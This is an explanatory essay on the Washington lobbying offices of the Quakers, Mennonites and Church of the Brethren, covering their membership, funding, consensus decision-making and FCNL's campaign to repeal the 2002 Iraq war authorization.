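# Quaker and Mennonite Lobbies in Arms Control: How They Work, What They Changed and Whether AI Could Have an Equivalent

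## The peace churches, their Washington offices and the powers of Congress over weapons

The historic peace churches are the Religious Society of Friends (Quakers), the Mennonites and the Church of the Brethren, three Christian bodies that have long taught pacifism. All three are small in the United States, and all have kept staff in Washington to lobby the federal government. Since the 1940s those staff have worked on conscription, nuclear testing, arms treaties and the military budget. How much they changed policy is open to dispute. They have one of the longer records of a small group lobbying about dangerous technology, so their experience has some bearing on whether AI safety could support a similar lobby.

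### What the refusal of war commits them to

The Quakers, or Friends, began in seventeenth-century England around George Fox, who taught that every person can reach God directly, without clergy or creed, through what Friends call the Inner Light. In 1660 early Friends circulated a declaration that the Spirit of Christ "will never move us to fight and war against any man with outward weapons". The Friends Journal issue *Pacifism and the Quaker Peace Testimony Today* (2026) opens with that passage, which American Friends still treat as the root of their "peace testimony". Mennonites come from the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe, whose members baptized only people old enough to choose the faith. Mennonite Church USA, their best-known American denomination, commits itself in its *Organizational Chart* (2026) to "rejecting violence and resisting injustice in all forms, and in all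 places". The Brethren started in Germany in 1708, and their annual conference declared in 1935 that all war is sin.

For an individual member this has mostly meant conscientious objection, refusing to serve as a soldier on grounds of belief, and often doing relief or hospital work instead. But Quakers, at least, don't make the teaching a test of membership. The Friends meeting in Fayetteville, North Carolina, worships in the family room of a counselling centre for service members, close to the country's most populous military base. Michelle Downey, who belongs to it, wrote in Friends Journal that veterans, military families and active-duty soldiers all attend, and that the meeting tries not to judge any of them. A Washington office can therefore speak for what its church teaches, but it can't promise that everyone who worships there agrees.

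A person can refuse to fight and have no opinion on what a government should spend on missiles. For generations, many Mennonites thought this was the right way to live, and they called it being "quiet in the land". Lobbying went further than personal refusal because it asked the state to act differently.

### How few they are

Tom Rockwell, an official of a Quaker regional body in the Midwest, gives a total of 94,000 Quakers in the United States in Friends Journal's *Facing the Future*. About 38,000 of them belong to an evangelical branch that will no longer affiliate with almost any other Quaker group in North America. Rockwell suspects the true national figure could be as low as 30,000, a guess based on his experience of padded membership rolls.

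The Friends World Committee for Consultation, which links Quaker bodies across the world, collects the underlying numbers. FWCC (2022) reported 24 percent fewer US meetings and churches in 2020 than in 2010, and 12 percent fewer members and attenders, but warned that it had probably missed some congregations and that others sent in no figures. An older FWCC series, compiled by the blog Quaker Ranter in *North American Quaker statistics 1937 – 2017* (2018), gives only 81,392 Friends for the United States and Canada together in 2017. That is lower than Rockwell's total for the United States alone, most likely because the 2020 census asked for attenders as well as members. Numbers have clearly fallen over the long run. The same series gives 122,780 for 1967, and Hinshaw's *Fifty Years of American Quaker Statistics* likewise found more than 122,000 for 1964.

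Mennonite Church USA had just over 42,000 members in about 411 congregations in July 2026. It is only one of many Mennonite groups in the country, which together have far more members. Mennonite World Conference's *Membership, map and statistics* counts 2.13 million baptized Anabaptists worldwide, with 30.5 percent of them, or about 650,000 people, in many separate churches in North America.

The most recent detailed membership count for the Church of the Brethren is for 2022. *Yearbook reports Church of the Brethren denominational statistics for 2022*, by the denomination's news director, Brumbaugh-Cayford, gives a total of 81,345, down from 124,408 in 2008. Only 45 percent of congregations sent in figures for 2022, and the compilers used older figures for the rest. Average attendance at worship was 20,733, about a quarter of the membership. The church had been losing between 4,400 and 7,100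 members a year, so the total is probably well below 80,000 by now.

The Quakers, Mennonite Church USA and the Brethren together number roughly 217,000 people, or about one American in 1,600. Even if the true number of Mennonites behind the Washington work is several times larger, hardly any member of Congress could lose a seat over these churches' votes, so anything the offices have achieved did not come from electoral threats.

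### The offices and their division of labour

The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), the oldest of the organizations, has policy staff in Washington but puts most of its effort into organizing and education rather than lobbying. It runs relief programmes, publishes studies, and trains and supports local campaigners. Quakers founded it in Philadelphia in 1917, weeks after the United States entered the First World War, so that young men who refused to fight could do relief work in France. It shared the 1947 Nobel Peace Prize with its British counterpart.

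The draft prompted Quakers to build their own, separate lobby. In 1940, the Friends War Problems Committee worked with the officials drafting the first peacetime conscription law. Friends came to feel that they needed a broader, more permanent body to deal with the peace that would follow the war. On 11 June 1943, 52 Friends from 15 yearly meetings (regional associations of Quaker congregations) met at Richmond, Indiana, and founded the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL). The archive guide to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Friends Committee on National Legislation Records* traces the organization to the War Problems Committee. E. Raymond Wilson ran FCNL until 1962 and Edward Snyder until 1990.

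FCNL lobbies in the neutral sense of the word, meaning that its staff try to influence particular decisions by legislators and officials. By its own account, it began by opposing conscription and supporting aid to war-torn Europe, but its agenda quickly widened. Its staff have always had to divide their time between arms control and other issues. Its files from the late 1940s and 1950 cover refugees, the claims of interned Japanese Americans, surplus potatoes and the hydrogen bomb, and its agenda today includes climate policy and Native American health care.

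Wilson also thought FCNL should take up causes it was sure to lose for now. FCNL still quotes Wilson's reason, that some causes "cannot be won in the future unless the goals are staked out now". This comes close to what the churches call witness, which means publicly stating a moral conviction because one believes it is true, whether or not it is likely to prevail. A single FCNL campaign can be both lobbying and witness, which makes its success hard to judge, because a campaign that loses a vote may still have succeeded as witness.

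The Mennonites came to Washington a quarter-century later, with more hesitation. Their joint relief agency, Mennonite Central Committee (MCC), dates from July 1920, when several Mennonite conferences met at Elkhart, Indiana, and pledged to feed hungry people in Russia and Ukraine. Mennonite leaders testified before congressional committees 13 times between 1940 and 1967, always about conscientious objection. Then, in May 1967, Congress nearly passed a bill that would have put objectors under military authority. The Mennonite thinker Guy Hershberger concluded that congressmen knew the Mennonites less well than either side had supposed. Rachelle Lyndaker Schlabach, who directed MCC's Washington office at its fiftieth anniversary, tells this story in Mennonite World Review's *Eyes, ears — and a voice — in Washington*.

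MCC had motives besides the scare. It had workers in Vietnam during the war, and in 1966 the executive committee of its Peace Section had said it was inconsistent for Mennonites to be willing to testify for their own interests but not for the rights of others. On 1 July 1968 the Peace Section opened the MCC Washington Office, with Delton Franz as director, on behalf of Mennonites, Mennonite Brethren and Brethren in Christ. The founders conceived it as a "listening post", according to Eastern Mennonite University's *MCC U.S. Washington Office reflects on 50 years of advocacy*. Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Mennonite Central Committee Collected Records* calls it a "listening and interpreting post", which is more accurate, since the staff were also to carry church members' concerns to the government. Some Mennonites feared that they would have less influence on Washington than it would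 have on them.

In 2018 Schlabach wrote that the office was no longer just a listening post. It analysed policy, arranged meetings with officials and encouraged church members to become advocates. Its priorities that year were immigration, mass incarceration, North Korea, Nigeria and Syria. Military spending had been one of its original concerns, but by then it dealt with weapons mainly through its work on countries where MCC had people. FCNL is therefore the main office to study for most of the history of arms control, with the Mennonites as an occasional partner. The two offices have close ties, and Theo Sitther, once a senior legislative associate at the MCC office, had moved to FCNL by the time of the anniversary.

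The Church of the Brethren has run a small Washington office, known in recent years as the Office of Peacebuilding and Policy. FCNL's staff dealt with Brethren colleagues from the 1940s on, according to FCNL's papers. The Quaker United Nations Office, also a smaller operation, works in New York and Geneva. Its staff deal with diplomats, often in private, and do not lobby Congress.

### Arms control, disarmament and test bans

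The peace churches reject all war, but much of their Washington offices' work has been for arms control rather than disarmament, the abolition of weapons. Arms control limits the testing, number, type or use of weapons and leaves the rest of the arsenal in place. The New START treaty of 2010, for instance, limited the nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy but abolished no category of them. A pacifist who supports such a treaty accepts, for the time being, the weapons it permits. The Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s is disarmament in the strict sense. It outlaws a whole class of weapon, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023. FCNL lobbied for both agreements.

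A test ban prohibits nuclear explosions. It can be complete or partial, like the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests. A moratorium is a temporary halt to testing that a government can declare on its own and end when it likes.

### Where Congress can change weapons policy

The president commands the armed forces and negotiates with other countries, and so starts with most of the initiative. Congress has four main ways to intervene.

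The first is authorization, the kind of law that permits a programme. Every year the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the main defence policy law. It sets out which programmes may go ahead and at what level of spending, and it attaches conditions. These may forbid the Pentagon to deploy a weapon, or only require it to report to Congress first.

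Authorizing a weapon in the NDAA does not fund it. Funding requires an appropriation, a separate law from separate committees, and an authorized weapon cannot proceed if the appropriators leave it out. They can also forbid the spending of any funds on a named purpose, which can halt an activity without repealing the law that allowed it. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, builds nuclear warheads, so their money comes through the energy and water bill, a distinction that matters for the history of testing. In 1974 Snyder led an FCNL effort to cancel $474 million in appropriations for the South Vietnamese military, a well-chosen target because Congress could refuse to fund an army even though it could not command one in the field.

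Both kinds of bill go through subcommittee, full committee and the floor in each house, and negotiators then reconcile the two versions. This gives a weapon's critics and supporters several chances every year to influence the legislation.

Treaties follow a different process and are much harder to approve. After the president signs a treaty, the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings. Two thirds of the senators voting must then consent, sometimes with conditions, before the president can ratify it. If all 100 senators vote, consent takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block any treaty. The House has no vote. A treaty can also stall without a Senate vote. Sam and Miriam Levering lobbied from FCNL's office for the Law of the Sea Treaty and helped to shape its text. It opened for signature in 1982, but the full Senate has never voted on it. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by making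 an agreement that isn't a treaty, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a later president can drop such an agreement just as easily.

The last of the four is the override, which lets Congress enact a bill the president has vetoed if two thirds of those voting in each house pass it again. Congress rarely does this with defence bills, but after Donald Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, it overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. In most years a president who wants a weapon needs only 34 loyal senators to protect it from a bill whose sole purpose is to ban it. Opponents of weapons therefore try to attach their measures to a larger bill that is likely to pass, which congressional staff call a legislative vehicle, because a president will be reluctant to veto the whole defence budget to get rid of one paragraph.

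### What counts as an effect

When a measure passes, everyone who lobbied for it can claim a share of the credit. A lobby's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and this is seldom easy to establish. For example, the draft rules of 1917 exempted from combat only members of recognized pacifist churches, whereas the draft law of 1940 covered anyone who objected to war by reason of religious training and belief. The guide at Swarthmore College Peace Collection attributes the improvement "in great part" to the persistence of the Friends War Problems Committee. That may be right, but Wilson and other FCNL staff did most of the work of organizing the papers the guide describes, and Wilson wrote much of the historical background to them, so the credit probably comes from the Quaker lobbyists themselves. Other churches were also lobbying,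 and officials who remembered the trouble with objectors in the army camps of 1918 had their own reasons to want a better system.

Testimony from legislators is stronger evidence. According to FCNL, Representative Henry Reuss, who championed the Peace Corps in Congress, called FCNL's part in creating it "pivotal". This still calls for some caution, since legislators are generous to their allies and FCNL chose which praise to publish. The strongest evidence would come from close votes in which a lobby can name the members it persuaded and those members, or their staff, agree.

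## Who pays for the lobbies, who sets their positions and whom they represent

FCNL has lobbied in Washington for 83 years, and for much of that time the church behind it has been shrinking. It has lasted by building up property, investments and a list of supporters that extends well beyond Quaker meetings. The Mennonite and AFSC offices are funded from the budgets of much larger relief agencies, and they have had more trouble showing that they speak for their churches.

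### What the tax code allows

Gifts to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code are tax-deductible, but the charity must stay out of elections and can't make lobbying a substantial part of its work. A social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. FCNL itself is a 501(c)(4), while the FCNL Education Fund, a 501(c)(3), pays for research, analysis and education. Another sister organization, Friends Place on Capitol Hill, houses visiting groups.

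Senior staff work for both the lobby and its related organizations. Bridget Moix, who heads FCNL as general secretary, works 13 hours a week for the lobby and 27 for the related organizations, according to FCNL's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2025. Her salary of about $200,000 is split in the same proportion.

Few religious advocacy groups pair a charity with a 501(c)(4), as FCNL does. Of the 216 groups in Pew Research Center's *Lobbying for the Faithful* (2012), 82 percent were charities only, 13 percent had such a pair, and ten groups were 501(c)(4)s alone. The drawback for FCNL is that the money it can use most freely is also the hardest to raise. It repeatedly tells supporters in its annual reports that its greatest need is for gifts to the 501(c)(4).

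MCC and AFSC are both charities, but the limit on lobbying probably constrains them less than it would a free-standing lobby, because each Washington office is a small part of a big relief agency. Activity around elections is riskier for them. From 1970 the MCC office published a yearly record of how members of Congress had voted on issues it cared about, and in five election years its newsletter suggested that readers use the record to judge candidates. After 1995 the office published the record every second year. Eshleman (2001), in *Thirty Years of MCC-Washington Office*, attributes the change to fear that election-year reports might cost MCC its tax status.

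### Donors, bequests and a building

FCNL and its sister bodies together took in $12.1 million in the year to June 2025 and spent $11.7 million. The lobby itself took in $5.3 million and spent $3.9 million. According to *Annual Report FY 2025* (Amor, 2025), contributions made up 67 percent of the group's income, investments and other income 16 percent, and bequests 12 percent. The rest came from rent, lodging and conference fees. Foundation donors include Ploughshares, which funds work against nuclear weapons, the Open Society Action Fund and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The report lists them without amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much FCNL's arms control work depends on them.

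Bequests have become important to FCNL. Its *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2024) shows them rising from $294,000 in 2020 to almost $3 million in 2024, while ordinary contributions fell from $7.6 million to $6.8 million. Even with the bequests, the group ran deficits of $1.5 million in 2023 and $0.7 million in 2024. In 2025 bequests fell to roughly $1.5 million, left by 23 estates. The generous bequests that an ageing church can provide will presumably decline eventually.

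FCNL is also halfway through a five-year campaign to raise $20 million. By the end of 2025 it had $9.3 million from 74 donors, according to FCNL's *Speaking Up for Peace, Justice, and Our Democratic System* (2026). The average is about $126,000 per donor. The annual report features a couple in San Antonio who fund their monthly gift from pet-sitting and other side jobs. FCNL has many such supporters, but a few dozen large donors provide its long-term money.

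The lobby's income varies widely from year to year. ProPublica's *Friends Committee On National Legislation*, a compilation of its tax filings, lists revenue of $2.3 million in 2023 and $7.1 million in 2024. Spending rose only from $4.2 million to $4.3 million, because FCNL could draw on its reserves in 2023 and rebuild them in 2024. Its endowment stood at $11.5 million at the end of 2025. FCNL's rule is to withdraw 5 percent of the endowment's three-year average balance each year, which should provide about half a million dollars, some of it earmarked for "sustained levels of lobbying".

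The FCNL group also has property, with a book value of $7.5 million in June 2024. FCNL's headquarters is on Second Street NE, a short walk from the Senate offices, and has a banner outside addressed to Congress. Friends Place housed 1,750 guests in the 2024 financial year. It cost $803,000 to run, while the whole group earned only $432,000 from rent and lodging, so it doesn't make a profit. It is valuable because it gives people who come to Washington to lobby a place to stay and train.

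Investments are a risky source of income. FCNL's head told supporters in June 2009 that advocacy spending had fallen from $4.6 million to roughly $3 million in two years, mainly because the financial crisis had shrunk its investments. Pew Research Center found that 57 of the 102 religious lobbies with figures for both years spent less in 2009 than in 2008. Median spending among the 129 groups with recent accounts was nearly $950,000, and four in five of the groups with staffing data employed 12 people or fewer in the Washington area. FCNL, which had 57 staff at the end of 2025, is large for a religious lobby.

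Pew's totals are easy to dispute. The survey first appeared in 2011 with 212 groups, and the revised edition of May 2012 has 216. Its lead researcher, the political scientist Allen Hertzke, counted lobbying, lawsuits, approaches to federal agencies and the education of a group's own followers as advocacy. Groups kept their books differently, and Pew acknowledged that other researchers might have chosen different figures. The choice matters a lot for FCNL, whose 501(c)(4) spent only $1.8 million in the year to June 2011, so the $3 million for 2009 almost certainly includes the Education Fund. Pew's figures are good enough to show that FCNL is several times the size of a typical religious lobby, but not how much any group spent on persuading Congress.

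### What FCNL's lobbying figures count

The same problem affects a more recent number. Legis1, a website that tracks lobbying, reports that FCNL spent $1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and had 23 in-house lobbyists. The amount is believable if it covers nearly everything the 501(c)(4) does. That body spent $3.9 million in the previous financial year, including $1.1 million on fundraising, for an average of about $970,000 a quarter.

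Legis1's long-run total is further evidence of this breadth. By its count, FCNL's disclosures since 2003 add up to $57.3 million. The 501(c)(4) spent only about $42 million on all purposes between 2011 and 2024, so the disclosures must include most of its running costs. Federal rules permit this. An organization can report its lobbying under the disclosure law's definition, which covers research and preparation as well as meetings, or under the tax code's definitions.

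FCNL's tax return gives a better idea of what it spends on Capitol Hill itself. In the year to June 2025, the 501(c)(4) spent $886,000 on its legislative programme, less than it spent on fundraising, and $1.3 million on organizing supporters around the country. The $886,000 overstates spending on direct lobbying. All but one of the legislative team are registered lobbyists, but FCNL told the tax authorities that only a small portion of their work consists of asking lawmakers to pass or defeat a bill. But the Education Fund also pays part of their wages, so no single line in the accounts shows the cost of direct lobbying.

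The figure of 23 lobbyists is higher than the 16 people FCNL named in its *Lobbying Report* (2026). FCNL signed this federal disclosure in March 2026, and the bills in it suggest that it covers the last months of 2025. The 16 include Moix and Amelia Kegan, who also have an organization to run. Numbers can change between quarters, and the 23 may include both outgoing and incoming assistants, since many one-year posts turn over in the third quarter. This is a guess, but either way FCNL does not have 23 experienced lobbyists at work. Legis1 compares FCNL's $1 million with the $40,000 that the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, reported for an earlier quarter. The gap in time spent with legislators is probably much smaller than 25 to one.

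### Staff who stay and staff who pass through

FCNL has had five heads since 1943. Moix lobbied for it in the 2000s, served unpaid on its board, including time as clerk (the Quaker term for a chair), and became general secretary in January 2022. The other offices have also had long-serving leaders. Delton Franz was still directing the MCC office in 1993, 25 years after it opened, and James Matlack ran AFSC's Washington office for 17 years. A small lobby benefits greatly from long service because congressional staff come to trust a person more than an organization. Eshleman notes that the legislative director to Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, rated FCNL's Edward Snyder above every other lobbyist and said that Hatfield would phone Snyder.

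FCNL also recruits young people. It pays assistants to work in Washington for 11 months, and organizers aged 19 to 30 to work in their home districts for ten. The organizers' program, the Advocacy Corps, has had 185 participants since 2015. More than 300 young people came to FCNL's lobbying weekend in March 2025. The lobby's share of the cost of these programs was $356,000 that year. Some participants stay on, including Rachel Overstreet of the Choctaw Nation, who joined the Advocacy Corps in 2022 and now lobbies for FCNL on Native American issues.

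None of these recruits has to be a Quaker, which helps FCNL as Quaker membership declines. The average age of its staff is 38, and the average age of its governors, who are Quakers, is 64. Its email list had 140,000 working addresses at the end of 2025, more than the highest estimate of the number of Quakers in the country. A volunteer team in Normal, Illinois, includes Methodists, Mennonites, Catholics and Unitarians. FCNL's supporters are therefore no longer quite the same people as those who set its positions.

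### How FCNL decides without voting

Every two years, before a new Congress, FCNL's Policy Committee asks Quaker meetings and churches across the country which issues the lobby should put first. Friends in each place talk it over, sometimes in several sessions, and send back whatever they can agree on. The committee then drafts a short list of priorities from the replies.

The draft then goes to the General Committee, which meets every November. Around 2000 it had 240 members, and Eshleman found that 26 yearly meetings and seven national Quaker organizations had chosen most of them. The committee decides without voting. The clerk listens to the discussion, tries to put into words what the group seems to think, and reads it back as a draft minute, the formal record of a decision. Anyone can object. A member who disagrees but doesn't want to hold up the rest can "stand aside", but if a serious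 objection remains, the committee postpones the matter or drops it. If none remains, the clerk has found the "sense of the meeting" and the committee adopts the minute.

Staff choose bills and tactics within the priorities that come out of this. A longer policy statement underlies the priorities and sets out what lobbyists may say on other subjects. The General Committee revises it by the same method, but more slowly. In 2025 the committee added a policy on artificial intelligence to guide the lobbyists' further work on the subject. FCNL also reports back to Friends. The letter to them in its *2026 Report to Yearly Meetings* (2026) begins with the administration's use of force in Venezuela, Iran and Minneapolis.

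This way of deciding helps a lobby because a position reached this way is unlikely to split its supporters later. But it is slow and leaves gaps. For decades FCNL took no position on abortion because Friends couldn't unite on one. It also hides how much people disagree. FCNL says its General Committee unanimously approved the current strategic plan in 2023, after more than a year of consultation. But every decision made under Quaker procedure passes without open opposition, so unanimity is weak evidence of how many members were keen.

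A bigger weakness is that the Friends who take part don't represent all American Quakers. The 15 members of the Executive Committee listed in the 2025 annual report come from ten yearly meetings, none of them in the evangelical branch, which has about 40 percent of American Quakers. Unhappy Friends can't vote anyone out, because FCNL legally has 14 voting directors and no members with the power to elect them. Friends influence it by taking part and giving money, and those who dislike its politics mostly do neither.

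### AFSC's turn to professional staff

AFSC drifted far from Quaker meetings while keeping Quaker procedure. Ingle (1998), in *The Cold War's Effect AFSC, 1947-49*, a critical history, traces the change to the late 1940s. In 1947 only 32 percent of AFSC's 597 staff worldwide were Quakers. A corporation of about 250 people legally owned it but did little more than hear reports and ratify nominations. A board of about fifty Friends provided the real oversight. It met monthly in Philadelphia, and only members living nearby had much influence.

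In April of that year, 17 people, most of them apparently staff, spent a weekend at the home of Eleanor Stabler Clarke, an assistant executive secretary. In the agenda, Clarke asked how far AFSC should remain a Quaker institution and how far it should try to lead a general peace movement. Clarence Pickett, the executive secretary, argued for replacing short-term volunteers, who he thought contributed very little, with career workers. Others wanted recruiters to put less weight on pacifism. Pickett wrote afterwards that he felt "some dread" of the move and had never wanted AFSC to become a professional agency, but he went ahead with it.

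Ingle thinks this gradually turned AFSC into one more secular pressure group, and a rather tame one, since its new political programme accepted most of Washington's existing views on America's role in the world. Making decisions without votes was no safeguard against this. Ingle points out that it gives the chairman immense power to say what the meeting has decided, and AFSC's chairman and Pickett went over the business together on the morning before each board meeting.

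The evidence for the drift is good, but whether one accepts Ingle's verdict on it depends on what one thinks AFSC was for. A volunteer who speaks only English and leaves after a year may be an admirable witness but not much use in a refugee camp, and the same is true of a lobbyist. When AFSC opened a Washington office in 1982, it put a committee of lay people in charge. They resigned in frustration after two years because they couldn't plan the office's work in advance, and Matlack then consulted AFSC's programme staff instead. Volunteers who meet only occasionally find it hard to supervise work that follows Congress's timetable. FCNL handles this by having its General Committee set priorities and leaving the daily choices to staff.

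### The Mennonite office and Mennonite voters

Staff in the MCC office chose the issues in consultation with MCC's administrators, and relief workers' experience influenced their choices more than church resolutions did. To measure the results, Eshleman, a political scientist, used the office's voting records for 1970 to 1997, which contained 355 votes in Congress that staff had picked as important. Defence and the military accounted for 41 percent of these votes, civil rights, poverty and the death penalty for 31 percent, foreign aid, human rights and the Middle East for 18 percent, and other domestic matters for 10 percent. Eshleman then calculated how often the average member of each party had voted in line with the office's position.

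| Period | House Democrats | House Republicans | Senate Democrats | Senate Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 67.7% | 30.2% | 74.4% | 39.3% |
| 1981–1988 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 69.5% | 29.4% |
| 1989–1997 | 75.0% | 18.9% | 73.5% | 19.4% |

Democrats in both chambers agreed with the office more than Republicans did in each of the 27 years. FCNL's ratings were nearly the same as the office's, at 69 percent for House Democrats and 19 percent for House Republicans between 1989 and 1998.

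Mennonites themselves were more conservative than the office. In 1989, 71 percent of those with a party preference were Republicans, and 72 percent of Mennonite voters had backed George H. W. Bush in 1988, compared with 54 percent of voters nationally. Only a fifth of Mennonites wanted higher welfare benefits. They were closer to the office on capital punishment, with 40 percent against it, 34 percent for it and the rest unsure. The surveys included no direct question about military spending, the office's largest subject, so members' views on it are unknown.

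The scores need careful reading because staff selected the votes, and the issues that reach a recorded vote tend to be ones the parties are already fighting over. Daryl Byler, then the office's director, objected that much of its most popular work, such as getting export licences for relief supplies, never showed up in a voting record. The office also did not move steadily leftwards. Eshleman attributes the falling Republican scores to the party's loss of moderates. Senator Hatfield had agreed with the office 85 percent of the time over 25 years, but his Republican successor agreed on three votes out of ten in 1997. Still, the gap of fifty points in the later years is too wide to be explained by the choice of votes.

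The members didn't seem to mind. Slightly more than half of them favoured having a Washington office in 1972, and more than 70 percent did by 1989, possibly because few knew what the office was saying. Its newsletter had 1,256 subscribers in 1997, including 110 churches, schools, libraries and organizations. Others may have been content to let the office do its work while they voted as they pleased.

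### Witness, effectiveness and the right to speak

The founders had wanted the office to represent Mennonites more faithfully than this. John Howard Yoder, the leading Mennonite theologian of the time, argued in 1964 that a church should speak to the state only from its own experience and from beliefs its members clearly share. Otherwise, he argued, its statements would be neither effective nor honest, and officials had already met plenty of church representatives who spoke for nobody. Guy Hershberger had written in 1951 that a lobbying organization would pervert the church's role. He accepted the creation of the office in 1968 on the understanding that it would stick to questions on which Mennonites were united, which were few beyond the draft and relief work.

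Raymond Wilson of FCNL had no such scruple about lobbying, even for causes sure to lose for now. A lobby that shares his view can also accept part of what it wants. Yoder didn't rule out accepting partial gains, and wrote of challenging the state to take one step at a time in the right direction. Elmer Neufeld, another Mennonite who had worked in Washington, warned in 1958 that Christians who tried to sway particular decisions should expect compromise and uncertainty.

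Franz described one such compromise in 1984, when he said that the office would have preferred a cut in military spending but was asking for a freeze "in order to be relevant and effective". Later, when Congress was considering limits on arms exports, Byler's office stated its objection to all such exports and then backed the limits. This seems a fair way to do both jobs, since it makes clear to legislators that the lobby is settling for less than it believes in. FCNL later faced the same choice over New START.

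Keith Graber Miller argued in a 1996 book that the Mennonite lobbyists had kept a character of their own, even if they asked for what other liberal churches asked for. In his account, their pacifism was more absolute, they relied more on workers back from overseas, Franz was unusually humble and quiet, and the office kept close ties to MCC's headquarters. Graber Miller compared their religious commitments to a bundling board, the plank that kept courting Amish couples apart in bed, because the commitments kept Mennonites from getting too close to other lobbies.

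Eshleman was not persuaded. Congressional staff praised other church lobbyists for the same low-key manner, and in a survey of nine groups, three brought field workers to Washington more often than MCC did. The stricter theology rarely produced a different policy, with exceptions such as the intervention in Somalia, where only AFSC shared MCC's position. Eshleman is more convincing on methods and policies, and Graber Miller on motive. Motive may keep an office going through decades of defeats, but a legislator deciding how to vote on a missile would hardly notice it.

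The remaining charge is that the office had no right to speak for Mennonites who disagreed with it. Eshleman replies that its job was to represent Mennonite principles and MCC's interests, not to poll the members. Hertzke had similarly argued that church lobbies in general act for their denominations' institutions, a theological tradition and a worldwide body of relief workers, missionaries and fellow believers, as well as for American churchgoers. Unlike a Mennonite farmer in Congo, Republican Mennonites already have representatives in Congress whom they helped to elect.

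This defence is reasonable if the lobbyists are clear about whom they speak for. An MCC worker can describe what American weapons did to a village without the agreement of most Mennonites in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. But a lobbyist needs that agreement to tell a Republican congressman that "Mennonites oppose" a defence bill, and the congressman may well know those voters better than the lobbyist does.

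## How the lobbyists work on Congress, and what research says such work can change

A church lobby affects the law only when a legislator puts its words into a bill. FCNL's campaign to repeal the 2002 Iraq war authorization is a well-documented recent example of how Quaker lobbyists work. An authorization for use of military force, or AUMF, is a law that lets the president fight a particular enemy. Congress passed one against Iraq in 1991, one after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and a second against Iraq in 2002. In December 2025 it repealed both Iraq laws in a short section on page 290 of the 3,086-page NDAA. The campaign concerned war powers, but FCNL lobbies Congress on weapons in much the same way, often through the NDAA.

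### Choosing a target and a vehicle

FCNL had always opposed the 2001 and 2002 authorizations, and from 2015 it worked with a coalition that lobbied against both. In 2018, when Heather Brandon-Smith joined FCNL's staff, the coalition decided to seek repeal of the 2002 law first. She called it "the low-hanging fruit", according to FCNL (2026). The government was using the 2001 law to justify military action in Syria, Somalia and elsewhere, so repealing it would have disrupted those operations. Repealing the 2002 law would not affect current operations, as FCNL (2019) pointed out at the time. That made repeal easier to support, but it would also change less.

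The repeal's supporters in Congress tried to pass it through both stand-alone bills and the NDAA. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) and a tally by FCNL (2021) together cover these attempts.

| Year | Vote | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | House adds repeal to its NDAA, 242–180 | Missing from the final law |
| 2020 | House approves repeal, 236–166 | Republican Senate never takes it up |
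| 2021 | House passes repeal, 268–161 | No Senate vote before the Congress ends |
| 2022 | House votes for repeal again | Does not become law |
| 2023 | Senate passes repeal of both Iraq laws | House does not follow |
| 2025 | Both houses put repeal in their NDAAs | Becomes law on 18 December |

The House and Senate had each voted for repeal by 2023, but in different Congresses, so the two votes could not combine to pass a bill. JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) gives this as the reason the earlier efforts failed. The NDAA avoids the problem because both houses pass a version every year. In 2025 both versions contained the repeal for the first time, which gave the negotiators little reason to reconsider it.

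A bill like this can also contain measures that a pacifist lobby opposes. The act that repealed the Iraq laws also raised the Pentagon's budget to nearly $1 trillion. In a statement on the finished law, FCNL (2026) welcomed the repeal but complained that many other provisions led away from the peaceful future Quakers want.

### Sponsors and votes

Lobbyists can't introduce amendments, so FCNL needed members of Congress who would. Its main ally in the House was Barbara Lee, a California Democrat who had cast the only vote in Congress against the 2001 authorization. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, joined her later. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Lee had left Congress by 2025, and Gregory Meeks of New York sponsored the final House amendment with Roy. A campaign this long has to outlast its sponsors, and a permanent office helps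 because it can brief new ones.

Lobbyists count votes to decide whom to visit, and FCNL has drawn up lists of undecided members, notably for the New START treaty. On the Iraq repeal, the key count was of Republican supporters, which rose from 19 in 2019 to 49 in 2021. FCNL's history dates the 49 votes to 2020, but Religion Unplugged's *An Iraq War Law Invites Presidential Overreach* attributes them to the 268–161 vote of June 2021.

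Repeal would have passed the House in 2021 without those 49 Republicans, because the other 219 supporters were already a majority of the 429 members voting. The main value of the Republican votes was to show senators that repeal had support in both parties. By September 2025 Republicans controlled the House. CBS News reported that the amendment passed by 261 to 167, with 212 Democrats and 49 Republicans in favour, so it would have failed without at least three Republicans. The day before, according to The Hill, Roy and two other members of the conservative Freedom Caucus, Ralph Norman and Morgan Griffith, had broken with their party's leaders.

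### Text and facts for the offices

An aide who handles a dozen subjects wants to know what a measure does, who supports it and what the lobbyist is asking for. For example, FCNL (2019) and about 60 other groups signed a letter asking the NDAA negotiators to retain Section 1270W of H.R. 2500. The groups argued that the 2002 law was unnecessary and that a president could exploit it to start a new war. An office can act on a request like that without doing its own research.

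FCNL has also supplied expertise over longer periods. In the 1960s, when the United States had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, FCNL brought Gene Boardman, a historian of China, to the capital for a year as its "Friend in Washington". Boardman held nearly 200 meetings with members of Congress and administration officials. FCNL credits him with convincing Representative Clement Zablocki of Wisconsin to hold the first congressional hearings on relations with China, in 1966. Senator William Fulbright then held hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee, which FCNL describes as pivotal on the path to détente.

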